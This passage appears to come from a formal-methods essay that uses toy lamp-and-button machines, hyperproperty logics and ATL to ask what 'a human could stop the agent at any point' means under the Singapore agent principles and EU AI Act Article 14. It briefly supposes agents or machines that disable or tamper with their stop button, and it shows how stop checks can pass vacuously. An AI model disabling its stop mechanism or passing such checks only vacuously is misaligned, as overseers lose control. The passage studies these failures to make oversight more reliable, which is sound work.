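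If P is always possible when the variable is recorded, it is still always possible after we hide the variable. Any visible beginning comes from one in which the variable is recorded, so we can continue that recorded beginning to P and then hide the variable again. The converse fails when a visible beginning is compatible with several hidden values, only some of which allow P.

The whole remark is correct if hiding a variable only makes it invisible and we still judge possibility from the full state. For example, the deaf machine can't halt, whether or not anyone can see its mode. The remark is also correct for visible runs if the visible history always determines the hidden value, as it would if the hidden variable counted the presses so far. And it is correct for the weaker claim that P happens in at least one run, because hiding a variable doesn't affect whether such a run exists.

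Lamport's proof method isn't affected, because it works on the specification before anything is hidden. The danger is applying the remark to a description that contains only visible traces.

### Not every hyperproperty is a HyperLTL formula

A condition can be a hyperproperty whether or not a particular logic can express it. HyperLTL can express only some hyperproperties, partly because all its trace quantifiers must come before temporal operators such as "always" and "eventually".

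Lamport's condition begins "for every trace, at every moment, there is a trace", so it doesn't have this form. The second trace may depend on the moment. If we move the trace quantifiers to the front, we get "for every trace π there is a trace π′", and a single π′ then has to work for all moments.

Suppose a machine obeys "stop" only at the first step and ignores it afterwards. The machine satisfies the HyperLTL formula "for every π there is a π′ on which the lamp is eventually off", because one run starts with "stop" and halts. But if the first press is "go", the machine can never halt, so it does not satisfy Lamport's condition.

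The original definition of HyperLTL, by Clarkson and colleagues, offers a way around this because it lets a formula mention signals that the system doesn't have, and these may take any values. We can use such a signal to mark one step on an additional trace. We can then require that for every trace π and every choice of mark, there is a trace π′ that agrees with π up to the mark and reaches P after it. The definition in Finkbeiner's survey doesn't allow extra signals, so this method isn't available there.

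Finkbeiner also reports that Bozzelli and colleagues proved that HyperLTL, under the later definition, cannot express a certain hyperproperty. For our machines, this hyperproperty is "there is a step at which the lamp is on in every run". To check it, we must fix the step before we look at the traces, and there may be infinitely many traces. A first-order logic that quantifies directly over the steps of each trace, and can identify steps that happen at the same time, expresses it easily and can also express Lamport's condition.

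Coenen and colleagues show that even stronger logics for trace sets exist. HyperQPTL, which adds quantifiers over signals to HyperLTL, can express promptness, the requirement that all runs reach some event within the same fixed number of steps. A machine whose runs all eventually halt still violates promptness if no single limit on the number of steps holds for every run.

Even these logics can't detect the deaf mode from visible traces. The visible traces do determine whether there is a step at which all the lamps are on, and the only obstacle there is that HyperLTL has no formula for it.

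The order of quantifiers also affects how hard it is to check a system. Finkbeiner reports that for finite-state systems a computer can, in principle, check every HyperLTL formula. A formula with only "for all" quantifiers, or only "there is" quantifiers, is about as hard to check as an LTL formula. Each switch between the two kinds can make the check exponentially harder. Lamport's condition contains such a switch, but if we have the machine's states, we can avoid the added difficulty by checking from each reachable state whether some path leads to P.

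### Quantifying over runs that the system may not have

HyperLTL's quantifiers normally range over the system's own traces. This makes it hard to say that a machine accepts every input. The statement "for every trace of the machine, the machine has a trace with the same inputs" is true of any machine, including one with no "stop" button.

*Flavors of Quantifiers in Hyperlogics* (Chalupa, Henzinger and Oliveira da Costa, 2025) studies a logic with two kinds of trace quantifier, one ranging over the system's traces and the other over all conceivable traces. A formula in this logic can require that for every conceivable trace, some trace of the system has the same inputs and produces an output at every step. A machine without a "stop" button fails this requirement, because none of its traces has the same inputs as a conceivable trace that contains a "stop".

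Another example from Chalupa and colleagues is a secrecy property, which requires that for any two traces of a system, some trace combines the secret of one with the public output of the other. A system whose secret and output are both always 0 satisfies this, but only because no other secret ever occurs. When they let the secret come from any conceivable trace, the same system no longer satisfies the property.

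Their logic also provides the mark we needed for Lamport's condition, because a conceivable trace can mark any step. We can therefore put every trace quantifier before every quantifier over time again. Chalupa and colleagues prove that formulas of this form express exactly what HyperQPTL can.

They then ask when a computer can decide whether a formula is satisfiable, meaning that at least one trace set meets it. A designer might want to check this before building a system from a list of requirements. The problem is decidable if all the trace quantifiers range over conceivable traces. It is also decidable if the quantifiers over the system's traces switch only from "there is" to "for all". In that case, we can keep only the finitely many traces that the "there is" quantifiers name and check the "for all" part on them.

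The opposite order, with "for all" before "there is", is harder because every trace in the set may require another one, and the set may have to be infinite. The problem is undecidable for formulas that begin with two "for all" quantifiers over the system's traces followed by one "there is". Chalupa and colleagues prove that putting the time quantifiers first doesn't remove the difficulty in general. Formulas with one such quantifier pattern can describe the computation of a machine with two counters, so a method for deciding them would also decide whether such a machine halts, which no algorithm can do.

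## Is "a human could still intervene" a claim about branches or about inputs?

In Singapore in 2026, researchers and officials drew up international guidance for AI agents. One of its principles is that human operators can pause, redirect or stop an agent "at any point" and reverse what it has done. The agent must also be unable to tamper with the means of stopping it. The EU's AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk AI systems. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 14* as it stood in July 2026, the people who oversee a system must be "enabled, as appropriate and proportionate" to intervene or to interrupt it with a stop button or equivalent control, which must let the system halt "in a safe state".

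The Singapore principle covers every moment. The Act's stop-button clause doesn't specify when the button has to work, although the same article requires that people be able to oversee the system effectively for as long as it is in use. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, points out that such rules rarely settle who may stop a system, when, or what counts as a safe state. Perez examined forty AI laws, policies and guidelines from several countries and found binding requirements about stopping in only seven.

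Both texts also have a logical gap, because "can stop the system" has at least three meanings, and a machine may satisfy some of them and fail the others.

### Three readings

We can state the three readings for a machine with a lamp and two buttons. The machine halts in a step if it moves to the halted state in that step. The lamp comes before the press in each step, so it first shows the halt at the next step.

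- Possibility: from every reachable state, some branch leads to a halt.
- Response: on every trace, whenever someone presses "stop", the machine halts in that step.
- Counterfactual: for every trace and every step, some trace of the machine is the same up to that step, then contains a "stop" and halts in that step.

Possibility is a branching-time property because it depends on what can still happen from each state, whereas response is a trace property because we can check each trace on its own. If pₙ is the press at step n and lₙ is the lamp's state at that step, a trace satisfies the response property when pₙ = stop implies lₙ₊₁ = off for every n.

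The counterfactual reading is a hyperproperty. For every trace t and every n, the trace set must contain a trace t′ that has the same presses and lamps as t before step n and the same lamp at step n. In t′, the press at step n must be "stop" and the lamp at step n + 1 must be off. Lamport's formula for "always possible" is similar but doesn't fix the press or the time of the halt.

The counterfactual reading comes closest to what people usually mean by a missed chance to intervene. Nobody pressed "stop" at noon, but somebody could have, and then the machine might have halted. We say "might" because the reading requires only one suitable trace. We could say the machine *would* have halted only if every trace with that beginning and a "stop" at noon contained the halt.

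### Which machines pass?

We compare the readings on the three machines from the earlier sections and two others. The disconnected machine is the reliable machine with its "stop" button disconnected, so "go" is the only press that can occur. The self-halting machine accepts both presses, but neither has any effect. At each step while running, it makes an internal choice to halt or keep running.

| Machine | Possibility | Response | Counterfactual |
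|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | Yes: one "stop" halts it | Yes: it obeys every "stop" | Yes: if we change any press to "stop", it halts |
| Flaky | Yes: it may obey the next "stop" | No: it may ignore a "stop" | Yes: on some trace it obeys that "stop" |
| Flaky-or-deaf | No: no branch from the deaf state leads to a halt | No: either mode may ignore a "stop" | Yes: a run in flaky mode can begin like any deaf run and then obey a "stop" |
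| Disconnected | No: it can only keep running | Yes, vacuously: no trace contains a "stop" | No: no trace contains a "stop" |
| Self-halting | Yes: it may halt at any step | No: it may keep running after a "stop" | Yes: on some trace it happens to halt in the step with the "stop" |

Someone who wants a machine that people can stop would presumably accept only the reliable one, but no single reading rules out all the others. The flaky and self-halting machines both satisfy the possibility reading, and the disconnected machine satisfies the response reading. Every machine in the table except the disconnected one satisfies the counterfactual reading.

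The readings that require only one suitable run also don't account for how likely that run is. Lamport thinks knowing that a system might do something has almost no practical use without knowing the probability. A flaky machine that obeys one "stop" in a million has the same row in the table as one that ignores only one in a million.

A machine can satisfy the response reading together with either of the other two and still be hard or impossible to stop, although the reliable machine is the only one in the table that satisfies either pair.

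For example, the reliable machine with a closed cover over its "stop" button satisfies possibility, because someone can open the cover in one step and press "stop" in the next. It also satisfies response, because it obeys every "stop". But it fails the counterfactual reading, because nobody can press "stop" in a step that begins with the cover closed. That one-step delay may be too long if the agent is about to do something irreversible.

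Another machine silently becomes either reliable or locked when someone switches it on. Nobody can press "stop" while it is locked. The machine satisfies response because it obeys every "stop" that occurs. It also satisfies the counterfactual reading, because every locked run consists of "go" presses with the lamp on, and a reliable run can begin the same way and then contain a "stop" that works. But possibility fails, because a locked machine can never halt.

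The flaky machine satisfies possibility and the counterfactual reading but not response. So none of the readings follows from the other two.

### Did the button cause the halt?

The self-halting machine satisfies the counterfactual reading even though its button does nothing. Lamport makes a similar observation about cash machines. People may want to require that a customer can withdraw money, but even someone with no account can do so if a meteorite hits the machine. He argues that they really want to require the machine to pay out if the customer presses the right buttons.

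We can detect the useless button by comparing what may follow a "stop" with what may follow a "go". When the flaky machine is running, it may halt after a "stop" but never after a "go". The self-halting machine may halt or keep running after either. The counterfactual reading doesn't capture this difference because it leaves out the traces in which someone presses "go" instead.

Researchers who study causes in reactive systems, which are systems that keep responding to inputs, do make this comparison. Finkbeiner, Frenkel and colleagues (2024), in *Synthesis of Temporal Causality*, build on a definition by Coenen and colleagues that starts from one actual trace and an effect on it, such as "the lamp eventually goes off". A condition on the inputs is a cause of the effect if three things are true:

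- The actual trace satisfies both the condition and the effect.
- Among the system's traces that violate the condition, those closest to the actual one lack the effect.
- No narrower condition would also do.

Closeness depends only on the inputs. One trace is at least as close as another if it changes only presses that the other also changes.

Suppose someone presses "go", then "stop", then "go" forever on the reliable machine, and the lamp goes off at step 3. The cause is "someone presses stop at step 2". In the closest trace where this condition is false, the press at step 2 is "go", all the other presses are the same, and the lamp stays on. A broader condition, such as "someone presses stop at some point", is also true of the actual trace, and the lamp would stay on if it were false. But it isn't the narrowest such condition, so it describes more than what mattered in this run.

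On the self-halting machine, the same presses may produce the same lamps. But if we change the "stop" to "go", some of the resulting traces still contain a halt. The "stop" was therefore not the cause of the halt, because the definition requires *all* the closest traces to lack the effect. The counterfactual reading requires only one trace with a halt.

This research usually explains past events, such as an error that a verification tool has found, but we can also apply the definition to a missed intervention. Suppose someone presses only "go" on the reliable machine, and take "the lamp stays on forever" as the effect. The cause is "nobody ever presses stop". The closest traces that violate this condition contain a single "stop", at any step, and the lamp goes off on each of them, so one press at any moment would have been enough.

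Finkbeiner and colleagues also had to handle a case with no closest trace. Suppose again that someone presses "go" forever, and we ask whether "she presses go infinitely often" is a cause of some effect. The traces that violate this condition contain only "stop" from some step onwards. We can always find a closer one by changing one of the "stop" presses back to "go", so none is closest. The requirement that all the closest traces lack the effect then holds for any effect, because there are no closest traces to check.

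Finkbeiner and colleagues therefore changed the requirement so that, for every trace that violates the condition, some trace at least as close to the actual one must lack the effect. They proved that this agrees with the original definition if closest traces always exist and no other trace of the system has the same inputs as the actual one. In an input-indexed machine, no two traces have the same inputs, so the second assumption always holds.

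*TempoBench (2025)* describes a procedure that applies the same idea step by step, changing the inputs at each point of a trace to find the smallest set of inputs necessary for an effect.

### When nothing tests the condition

The disconnected machine also satisfies response vacuously, as computer scientists put it, because it obeys every "stop" only in the sense that there are none. *What Causes a System to Satisfy a Specification?* gives the standard example, the requirement that every request eventually receives a grant. A system in which nobody ever sends a request satisfies it, which probably points to a mistake in the model or in the requirement.

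Engineers often rely on a model checker, a program that tests whether a model satisfies a formula. When the formula is false, the program gives them a counterexample to examine. When it is true, they may not look any further, and the result appears the same whether or not the formula holds only vacuously.

*Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) describes a simple test for this problem. It applies when the part of the formula we are testing occurs only once. We replace that part with "true" or "false", whichever makes the whole formula harder to satisfy, and run the model checker again. If the formula still holds, the original part made no difference.

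For example, response is the formula "always, if someone presses stop, the lamp is off at the next step". If we replace "the lamp is off at the next step" with "false", the formula means that nobody ever presses stop. This is still true of the disconnected machine, so that machine satisfied response vacuously. It is false of the reliable machine, so that machine satisfied response because of what the lamp did.

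*Bounded Loops* (2026) reports that vacuity checks are now standard in commercial model checkers, but that the software used to run AI agents has no equivalent. Developers using that software usually write their own checks as commands or test suites. A script that confirms that an agent obeyed every stop command will also pass if the agent never received one.

But a vacuity check shows only that a "stop" can occur somewhere, and the operator needs to be able to stop the machine at any point in a run. Suppose "stop" works only as the first press, and pressing "go" first disables "stop" permanently. The machine satisfies response non-vacuously, because one of its traces begins with a "stop" that works. Yet nobody can halt the machine after a single "go".

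### Why prove that a "q" may appear?

Lamport asked in 1998 why anyone should bother to prove that something is possible. His example was proving that a user can press the "q" key and that a "q" may then appear on the screen. We already know that the user can press the key, and it seems useless to learn only that a "q" might appear. It should be enough to prove instead that no "q" appears unless the user has typed one, and that a "q" eventually appears whenever the user types one.

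The same two conditions work well for our machines. "No q appears unless the user has typed one" becomes "the machine never halts unless someone presses 'stop'", which the self-halting machine violates. "A typed q appears" becomes response, which rules out the flaky and flaky-or-deaf machines. Both conditions are trace properties, so we don't seem to need branches or comparisons between runs.

The disconnected machine, however, satisfies both conditions. It never halts without a "stop", because it never halts, and it never ignores a "stop", because none occurs. Lamport describes the more general problem in a comment on his paper. A system that does nothing satisfies every requirement about what must never happen. He notes that researchers who describe processes algebraically usually exclude such systems by requiring the implementation to be bisimilar to its specification, so it must keep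 all the same possibilities.

Lamport answers his own question by saying that engineers reason about a mathematical model of the keyboard rather than the keyboard itself, and the model might be wrong. The user of a real keyboard can press "q" whenever she likes, so a model in which she can't is inaccurate, and proofs about it may not apply to the real keyboard. Proving that the press is always possible therefore checks the model. Lamport came to this view after learning that Bob Kurshan, whom he describes as very reasonable, regularly used his model checker to verify possibility properties.

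Suppose an engineer models the reliable machine but forgets to include the step for pressing "stop". Her model is then the disconnected machine. She can correctly prove that this model obeys every "stop", but the proof doesn't establish that the real machine does. If she also checks whether "stop" can occur in the model, the check fails and she finds the mistake.

Such a check can be simple. In his book, Lamport recommends using a model checker to test the claim that the event *never* happens, and hoping that it finds a counterexample. He considers this less informative than proving that the event is always possible, but more likely to help in practice because people will actually do it. He also suggests counting how many different steps in the model represent a user entering input. A count of zero shows that something is wrong, and a surprisingly low count may too.

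*Proving What's Possible* (2026), an article in the newsletter Computer Things by a consultant who writes formal specifications, gives an example. A requirement that a worker process always leaves its "Retry" state passes trivially if the process can never enter that state, so the consultant checks the claim "the process is never in Retry" and expects it to fail.

The article also identifies a weakness in this method. One path from one starting state is enough to produce the counterexample, even if the event is impossible from other starting states. If we model the flaky-or-deaf machine's two modes as two starting states, the claim "the lamp never goes off" fails because of the flaky mode, and an engineer who stops there won't notice that the deaf mode can never halt.

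### What if the system can disable the button?

Lamport's argument depends on the user being free to press the key. He recommends proving that a model allows the events "that the system cannot prevent". On this view, a failed possibility check means the model is wrong, because we already know the event is possible in reality.

We don't always know that a person can stop a machine. Computer Things mentions someone who couldn't shut down his computer because the settings program kept interrupting the shutdown. The Singapore principle also requires that an agent can't tamper with the means of stopping it, a requirement that would be unnecessary if no agent could ever tamper with them. If the disconnected machine accurately models a machine that has disabled its own button, the failed check has found a fault in the machine. In such cases, Lamport's claim that possibility properties may tell us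 nothing about the system itself seems too strong.

Lamport's paper offers a way to answer this objection. He classifies the claim that an action is available in every reachable state as a safety property, meaning a trace property for which any run that violates it does so at a definite moment. He could therefore agree that engineers should check whether "stop" is always available on the real system, and still treat its availability as an ordinary trace property.

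This is right as long as the traces record whole states, so that we can tell from each state which presses the machine would accept. Visible traces don't show this, so if nobody presses "stop" on a particular trace, we can't tell whether the button was available.

### When do response and the counterfactual reading coincide?

For an input-indexed machine, response and the counterfactual reading are equivalent. The proof assumes that the machine is input-enabled and that each sequence of presses has at most one run. Input-indexed machines meet both assumptions.

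Suppose first that the machine satisfies response. Take any trace t and any step n. Because the machine is input-enabled, someone could press "stop" at step n, whatever state the machine has reached on t. So some trace t′ matches t until the press at step n, which is "stop" in t′. By response, the machine halts in that step on t′, so t′ is the trace that the counterfactual reading requires.

This direction needs only the assumption that the machine is input-enabled. The disconnected machine isn't, and it satisfies response but not the counterfactual reading.

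Now suppose the machine satisfies the counterfactual reading, and take any trace t with a "stop" at step n. Some trace t′ is the same as t up to that press, also has a "stop" at step n, and has the lamp off at step n + 1, so the first n presses of t and t′ are identical. We need to show that the lamp is also off at step n + 1 of t.

If the lamp were on in t, someone could press "go" at step n + 1 in both runs, because the machine accepts every press. The two runs would then have the same n + 1 presses but different lamp states, which is impossible because each sequence of presses has at most one run. So the lamp must be off in t. This holds for every "stop" on every trace, as response requires.

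This direction requires the assumption that there is at most one run. The flaky, flaky-or-deaf and self-halting machines all accept every press, but the same presses can lead to several runs. These machines satisfy the counterfactual reading because one of those runs contains a halt, and they violate response because another doesn't. When there is only one run, "it might have halted" and "it would have halted" mean the same thing.

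The claim that a human could still intervene at any moment therefore comes down to two checks:

- "Stop" is available in every reachable state.
- On every run, the machine halts in any step in which someone presses "stop".

A machine that passes both checks satisfies all three readings, even if it makes internal choices. From any reachable state, someone can press "stop", and the machine will then halt. The covered machine, the sometimes-locked machine and the machine whose button locks after the first "go" fail the availability check. The flaky, flaky-or-deaf and self-halting machines fail the obedience check.

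If the traces record whole states, we can make both checks on one run at a time, without comparing the actual run with one in which somebody intervened. This seems the best reading of the Singapore principle. "At any point" and the ban on tampering both concern availability, and being able to stop the agent requires that it obeys. Neither check covers whether anyone would press the button.

Possibility is a weaker claim than response or the counterfactual reading, even for input-indexed machines. Suppose someone crosses the wires of the reliable machine, so that "stop" keeps it running and "go" halts it for good. The machine has one run for each sequence of presses, and it can always reach a halt, because someone can press "go". But pressing "stop" while it is running doesn't halt it, so it fails both response and the counterfactual reading.

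### What if the halt comes later?

So far, we have required the machine to halt in the same step as the press. This suits an escalator, Perez's example of a simple stop. Perez contrasts it with a process plant, which operators have to shut down in sequence. The AI Act requires that a system can come to a halt "in a safe state", which may also take several steps. We can allow for these delays by weakening both readings. Delayed response requires that every "stop" is eventually followed by a halt. The delayed counterfactual requires that, for every trace and every step, some trace is the same up to that step, then contains a "stop" and eventually halts.

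The proof still works if the machine halts some time after a "stop", as long as later presses can't affect the halt. Suppose the machine takes three steps to wind down and then halts, whatever anyone presses in the meantime. Two runs with the same presses up to and including the "stop" will then halt at the same time.

But suppose the machine asks for confirmation, as a lot of software does. The first "stop" only prepares it to halt. A second "stop" in the next step halts it, and a "go" cancels the request. This machine is input-indexed. It satisfies the delayed counterfactual, because at any moment someone could press "stop" twice, but it doesn't satisfy delayed response, because someone might press "stop" once and then "go" forever.

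The proof fails because t and t′ share their presses only up to the first "stop". The halt on t′ depends on the next press, which may differ on t.

All the machines in this table are input-indexed:

| Machine | Response, same step | Counterfactual, same step | Delayed response | Delayed counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Winds down in three steps | No | No | Yes | Yes |
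| Asks for confirmation | No | No | No | Yes |
| Crossed wires | No | No | No | Yes |

The last row shows how weak the delayed counterfactual is. On the machine with crossed wires, someone can press "stop", which does nothing, and then press "go", which halts it. This trace meets the condition because it contains a "stop" and later a halt.

For an input-indexed machine, the delayed counterfactual is equivalent to possibility. Suppose a halt is reachable from every state. Whatever has happened so far, someone can press "stop", and a halt is still reachable from the next state, so the trace that the counterfactual requires exists. Conversely, suppose the delayed counterfactual holds, and take any reachable state. Some run leads to that state, and some trace begins with the same presses as that run and later halts. Because the same presses always lead to the same state, this trace passes through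 the chosen state, so a branch from there leads to a halt.

"We could have stopped it" can therefore be a strong or a weak claim. If it means that a "stop" at that moment would have halted the machine at once, then for an input-indexed machine it is as strong as the response property. If it means that someone could have pressed "stop" and the machine could have halted at some later time, the claim is only that a halt was still possible.

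A rule that allows for a delay therefore has to specify which later inputs the halt may depend on. The person who presses "stop" can easily stop the confirming machine if she also controls the next press. If someone else controls the next press and presses "go", her request has no effect, and whether she can guarantee a halt depends on what strategies are open to her.

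## When can the human guarantee a stop?

The confirming machine halts only after two "stop" presses in a row. If an operator and a colleague take turns pressing, the operator can't guarantee a halt alone, but a halt is still possible because the colleague might press "stop" too.

To guarantee a halt, the human needs a strategy, which is a rule that gives her next press for every history she might face and leads to a halt whatever anyone or anything else does. "Press stop twice" and "press go until a red light flashes, then press stop" are both strategies. She might have a strategy and not use it, and whether the machine could influence her decision is a separate question.

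### From possibility to power

*Alternating-Time Temporal Logic* (Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman, 2002) defines a logic, ATL, for claims about what someone can bring about. It models a system as a game. At each step every player picks a move, and the current state and the moves together determine the next state. ATL replaces "on some path" and "on every path" with ⟨⟨A⟩⟩, where ⟨⟨A⟩⟩φ means that the players in A have strategies that guarantee φ whatever the others do. If A contains every player, ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ means "on some path", because together the players decide which path the game takes. If A is empty, it means "on every path".

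We can now write two claims that are easy to confuse:

- From every reachable state, some path leads to a halt: ∀□∃◇ halted.
- From every reachable state, the operator can force a halt: ∀□⟨⟨operator⟩⟩◇ halted.

Alur and colleagues call these collaborative and adversarial possibility. In their example, processors share a memory, and engineers had used a collaborative formula to check that no processor could become permanently blocked. That formula is true even if a processor can reach the memory only when all the others cooperate.

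In another example, a train can request entry to a railroad crossing, and a gate controller can grant, deny or delay the request. The controller can keep the train out forever by never granting the request. Once the controller grants it, the train either enters or gives up its permission, so it may still stay out, but the controller can no longer guarantee that.

We can find the states from which the operator can force a halt by working backwards. We start with the set of halted states and add every state in which she has a move that leads into the set whatever the others do. We repeat this until there are no more states to add. On the confirming machine, if she makes every press, the first round adds the state in which the machine is waiting for confirmation, and the second adds the running state. If her colleague makes every second press, we can add only the state in which he has just pressed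 "stop" and it's her turn. Alur and colleagues show that checking an ATL formula takes time proportional to the size of the game multiplied by the length of the formula.

If the operator makes every press on an input-indexed machine, she can guarantee a stop whenever one is possible, because each path corresponds to a sequence of presses that she can make. This includes the machine with crossed wires, which she can stop by pressing "go". On the flaky machine, a stop is possible but she can't guarantee it, because the machine may ignore every "stop" she presses.

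### Two buttons and a silent choice

Whether the human can guarantee a stop also depends on what she can see. Suppose two machines each have a lamp and two buttons, "left" and "right", only one of which is live. Both machines accept every press, but only the first matters. If her first press is on the live button, the machine halts. Otherwise it runs forever. The early machine silently picks the live button when someone switches it on, and the late machine silently picks it by coin toss after her first press.

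| First press | Live button (not in the trace) | Lamp from the next step on |
|---|---|---|
| left | left | off |
| left | right | on |
| right | left | on |
| right | right | off |

All four rows can occur on either machine, so the two machines have the same trace set, but their trees differ. After its silent choice, the early machine is in a state where one particular button is certain to halt it, while the late machine has no such state before the press.

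An engineer who can see the early machine's mode can guarantee a halt by pressing the live button. Seeing inside the late machine doesn't help her, because the coin hasn't landed yet. With either machine, an operator who sees only the trace knows only that the lamp is lit. Whichever button she presses, the other may be the live one, so she can't guarantee a halt.

In Alur and colleagues' original definition of ATL, a strategy assigns a move to each sequence of *states*. If the state includes the mode, ATL gives the engineer's answer for the early machine, which is too optimistic for the operator. To model the operator, we require her strategy to choose the same press after any two histories she can't tell apart. Such strategies are sometimes called uniform (*The Expressive Power of Epistemic μ-Calculus*, 2014).

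For a guarantee the operator can rely on, a uniform strategy must also work from every state she can't rule out. Suppose the early machine is in left mode. "Press left" is a uniform strategy and would halt it, but the operator doesn't know that this is the strategy to use.

Partial information can also make checking ATL formulas undecidable. Alur and colleagues show this in general, and *Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Semantics is Undecidable* (2011) proves it for players who remember everything they have seen. The undecidability comes from teams whose members see different things but have to coordinate. For a single operator and a finite-state machine, we can replace the machine's states with lists of the states the operator considers possible. She can always work out the current list, so the problem reduces to a game in which she sees everything relevant.

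### What the trace set settles

An operator who sees only the trace can guarantee the same trace properties on the early machine as on the late one, although the machines' trees differ. More generally, if a machine is input-enabled and she makes every press, its trace set alone determines whether she can guarantee a trace property by acting on the visible history, even if the machine makes internal choices. This follows directly from the definitions.

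Let lₙ be the lamp and pₙ the press at step n. A visible-history strategy is a function σ that gives each press from what she has seen so far:

pₙ = σ(l₁, p₁, …, lₙ₋₁, pₙ₋₁, lₙ)

Let T be the machine's trace set, and let O(σ) be the set of traces in T whose presses all obey σ. We need to show that the runs in which she follows σ have exactly the traces in O(σ).

One direction is immediate. If she follows σ, the run's trace is in T and its presses obey σ.

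For the other direction, any trace in O(σ) comes from some run of the machine, with some series of internal choices. At every step of that run, the press is the one σ prescribes for the visible history, so the run can occur when she follows σ.

So σ guarantees a trace property P exactly when O(σ) ⊆ P, and the human can guarantee P exactly when at least one σ does. This condition depends only on T and P, so her ability to guarantee P is a hyperproperty, the set of all T for which such a σ exists.

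The proof fails if her strategy can use hidden state. In one trace of the early machine, she presses "left" and the lamp stays on. This trace looks consistent with the rule "press the live button", because it doesn't record which button was live. But it occurs only in right mode, where the rule would have made her press "right". So the visible traces don't determine the outcomes of a strategy that depends on the mode. The early and late machines show that the traces don't determine whether a successful strategy of this kind exists either.

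The result also applies to the flaky and flaky-or-deaf machines, which have the same finite traces. The human can't guarantee a halt within ten presses, or any other limit, on either machine. With the manufacturer's fairness guarantee, their endless traces differ, and she can be sure of eventually halting the flaky machine by pressing "stop" at every step. She still can't be sure of halting the flaky-or-deaf machine, because it may be deaf.

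If we extended that guarantee to the deaf mode, the endless trace in which she keeps pressing "stop" in vain would disappear from T, and "always press stop" would seem to guarantee a halt on a machine that can't halt. Alur and colleagues describe a test that rules this out, called receptiveness, which requires that the system be able to continue every finite run into an acceptable endless one whatever its environment does. The manufacturer's original guarantee passes because the flaky mode can always obey a later "stop", but the extended one fails because a deaf machine can't satisfy it if she keeps pressing.

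### What if the machine refuses the press?

The result holds only if the machine accepts every press. The sometimes-locked machine has the same traces as the reliable machine, but it refuses every "stop" if it silently locks at the start.

If the human's strategy σ is to press stop at once, O(σ) contains only traces that halt, for both machines. On the reliable machine, this strategy does guarantee a stop. On the sometimes-locked machine, the button may not move when she pushes it. The trace has no label for her failed attempt, so O(σ) omits that outcome and the calculation gives the wrong answer.

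*Relating Alternating Relations for Conformance and Refinement* (Janssen, Vaandrager and Tretmans, 2019) records refusals explicitly. An input-failure trace may end with a note that the machine refused a particular input. A refusal counts as possible after a history if at least one state the machine might then be in refuses the input. The sometimes-locked machine has the record "stop refused" at the first step, and the reliable machine doesn't. If a refusal counts as failure, we can repair the result by requiring that no press σ prescribes is recorded as refused after a history that obeys σ.

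Input-failure traces are still not enough to tell whether the human can guarantee a stop if she can react to a refusal. Suppose a machine has two stop buttons and silently jams one of them when switched on, while a second machine may jam either button or both. She can stop the first machine by trying the other button if one is stuck, but she may be unable to stop the second. The two machines have the same input-failure traces because each trace ends at the first refusal. Janssen and colleagues point out that traces that continue after a refusal would distinguish more systems.

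It seems simplest to treat the attempt to press stop as the input, as Bolander and colleagues did with the locked door. The human can always try to press stop, and the trace records the attempt even if the button doesn't move. The machine then accepts every input, so the original result applies. Janssen and colleagues think it reasonable to assume real software accepts every input, though they find the assumption inconvenient when comparing specifications.

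### Matching a bit before or after seeing it

On both two-button machines, one button is always live, so for every choice the machine might make, there is a press that halts it. The operator still can't guarantee a halt on either machine. We therefore can't define her power by this condition, which leaves out strategies. A plain "for all, there exists" allows her press to depend on things she can't see, or even on things that haven't happened yet.

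The difference is clear in a game where, in each round n, the environment picks a bit eₙ and the human picks a bit hₙ. The human wins if the bits match in every round.

| Order in each round | For every sequence of e's, is there a matching sequence of h's? | Does she have a winning strategy? |
|---|---|---|
| Environment first | Yes | Yes: copy the bit she has just seen |
| Human first | Yes | No: the environment can pick the opposite bit |

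In both versions, "for every e there is an h" is true, because we choose the sequence h after we know all of e. But a human following a strategy must choose each bit of h as the game goes on. Her choice of hₙ may depend on e₁, …, eₙ if the environment moves first, but only on e₁, …, eₙ₋₁ if she does. When she moves first, the environment can defeat any strategy of hers in the first round.

Alur and colleagues give a pair of games that differ in this way. A process controls a bit x, which it can change from false to true but not back, and the environment controls a bit y. In the first game, the environment must set y without knowing what the process is doing to x in the same step. In the second, the environment can also choose to give y whatever value x is about to have. The two games have the same computations, but the environment can keep x and y equal forever only in the second.

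That example is consistent with the result about visible histories. A computation in Alur and colleagues' sense is a list of states. Both bits change in a single step, so the list doesn't show who could react to whom. In our traces, the lamp always comes before the press. If a modeller omits the order of events within a step, the trace set no longer determines what the human can guarantee.

The same gap matters to people who verify hyperproperties. One way to check a formula of the form "for every trace π there is a trace π′" is to use a game in which one player builds π step by step and the other builds π′ in reply. The formula is true if the second player has a winning strategy, but it may still be true if they don't. *Prophecy Variables for Hyperproperty Verification* (Beutner and Finkbeiner, 2022) gives the example of a system that can produce any sequence of bits. For every π, the system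 has a trace π′ that is always one step ahead of it. But the player who builds π′ has to guess the next bit of π, and the opponent can then choose the other one.

They help that player with prophecies, which are hints about the future of π. In this example, it is enough to tell the player whether the next bit is 0 or 1. They prove that for every finite-state system and every formula of this form, finitely many prophecies give the player a winning strategy exactly when the formula is true. A proof can use these hints because the formula lets us choose π′ when π is already complete. An operator gets no such hints about a running machine, so the game without prophecies is the right test of what she can do, even though it is an incomplete way to verify the formula.

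A player can also see too much, and then win even though the formula is false. An example is the formula "there is a trace π such that, for every trace π′, π always shows the bit that π′ showed one step earlier". It is false if the system can produce many different sequences, because no single π can follow them all. But a player who watches π′ while building π can win by copying it. *On Hyperproperty Verification, Quantifier Alternations, and Games under Partial Information* (Beutner and Finkbeiner, 2025) therefore lets the player who builds a trace see only the traces that come earlier in the formula. A win then proves the formula, whatever the order of its quantifiers. Games with several partly informed players are undecidable in general, but these games are decidable because the players' information forms a hierarchy.

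### Comparing runs that someone controls

ATL and its extension ATL* can express that the operator has a strategy, but they can't compare the run she brings about with another run. HyperCTL* can compare runs but can't express strategies. *HyperATL* (Beutner and Finkbeiner, 2022) defines a logic that does both. Its quantifier ⟨⟨A⟩⟩π means that the players in A have strategies such that every resulting path, named π, satisfies the rest of the formula, which can compare π with other named paths.

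They use it to correct generalized noninterference, a security condition that requires every secret to be compatible with every output and is too lenient. In one system, a scheduler decides which of two subprograms will read the next secret number. One subprogram leaks information if the number is odd, and the other if it is even. The system satisfies generalized noninterference because all the secret numbers are already fixed when we look for the trace that proves it, so we can always assign each number to the subprogram that keeps it safe. A real scheduler has to choose before the number arrives, so it can't avoid the leak.

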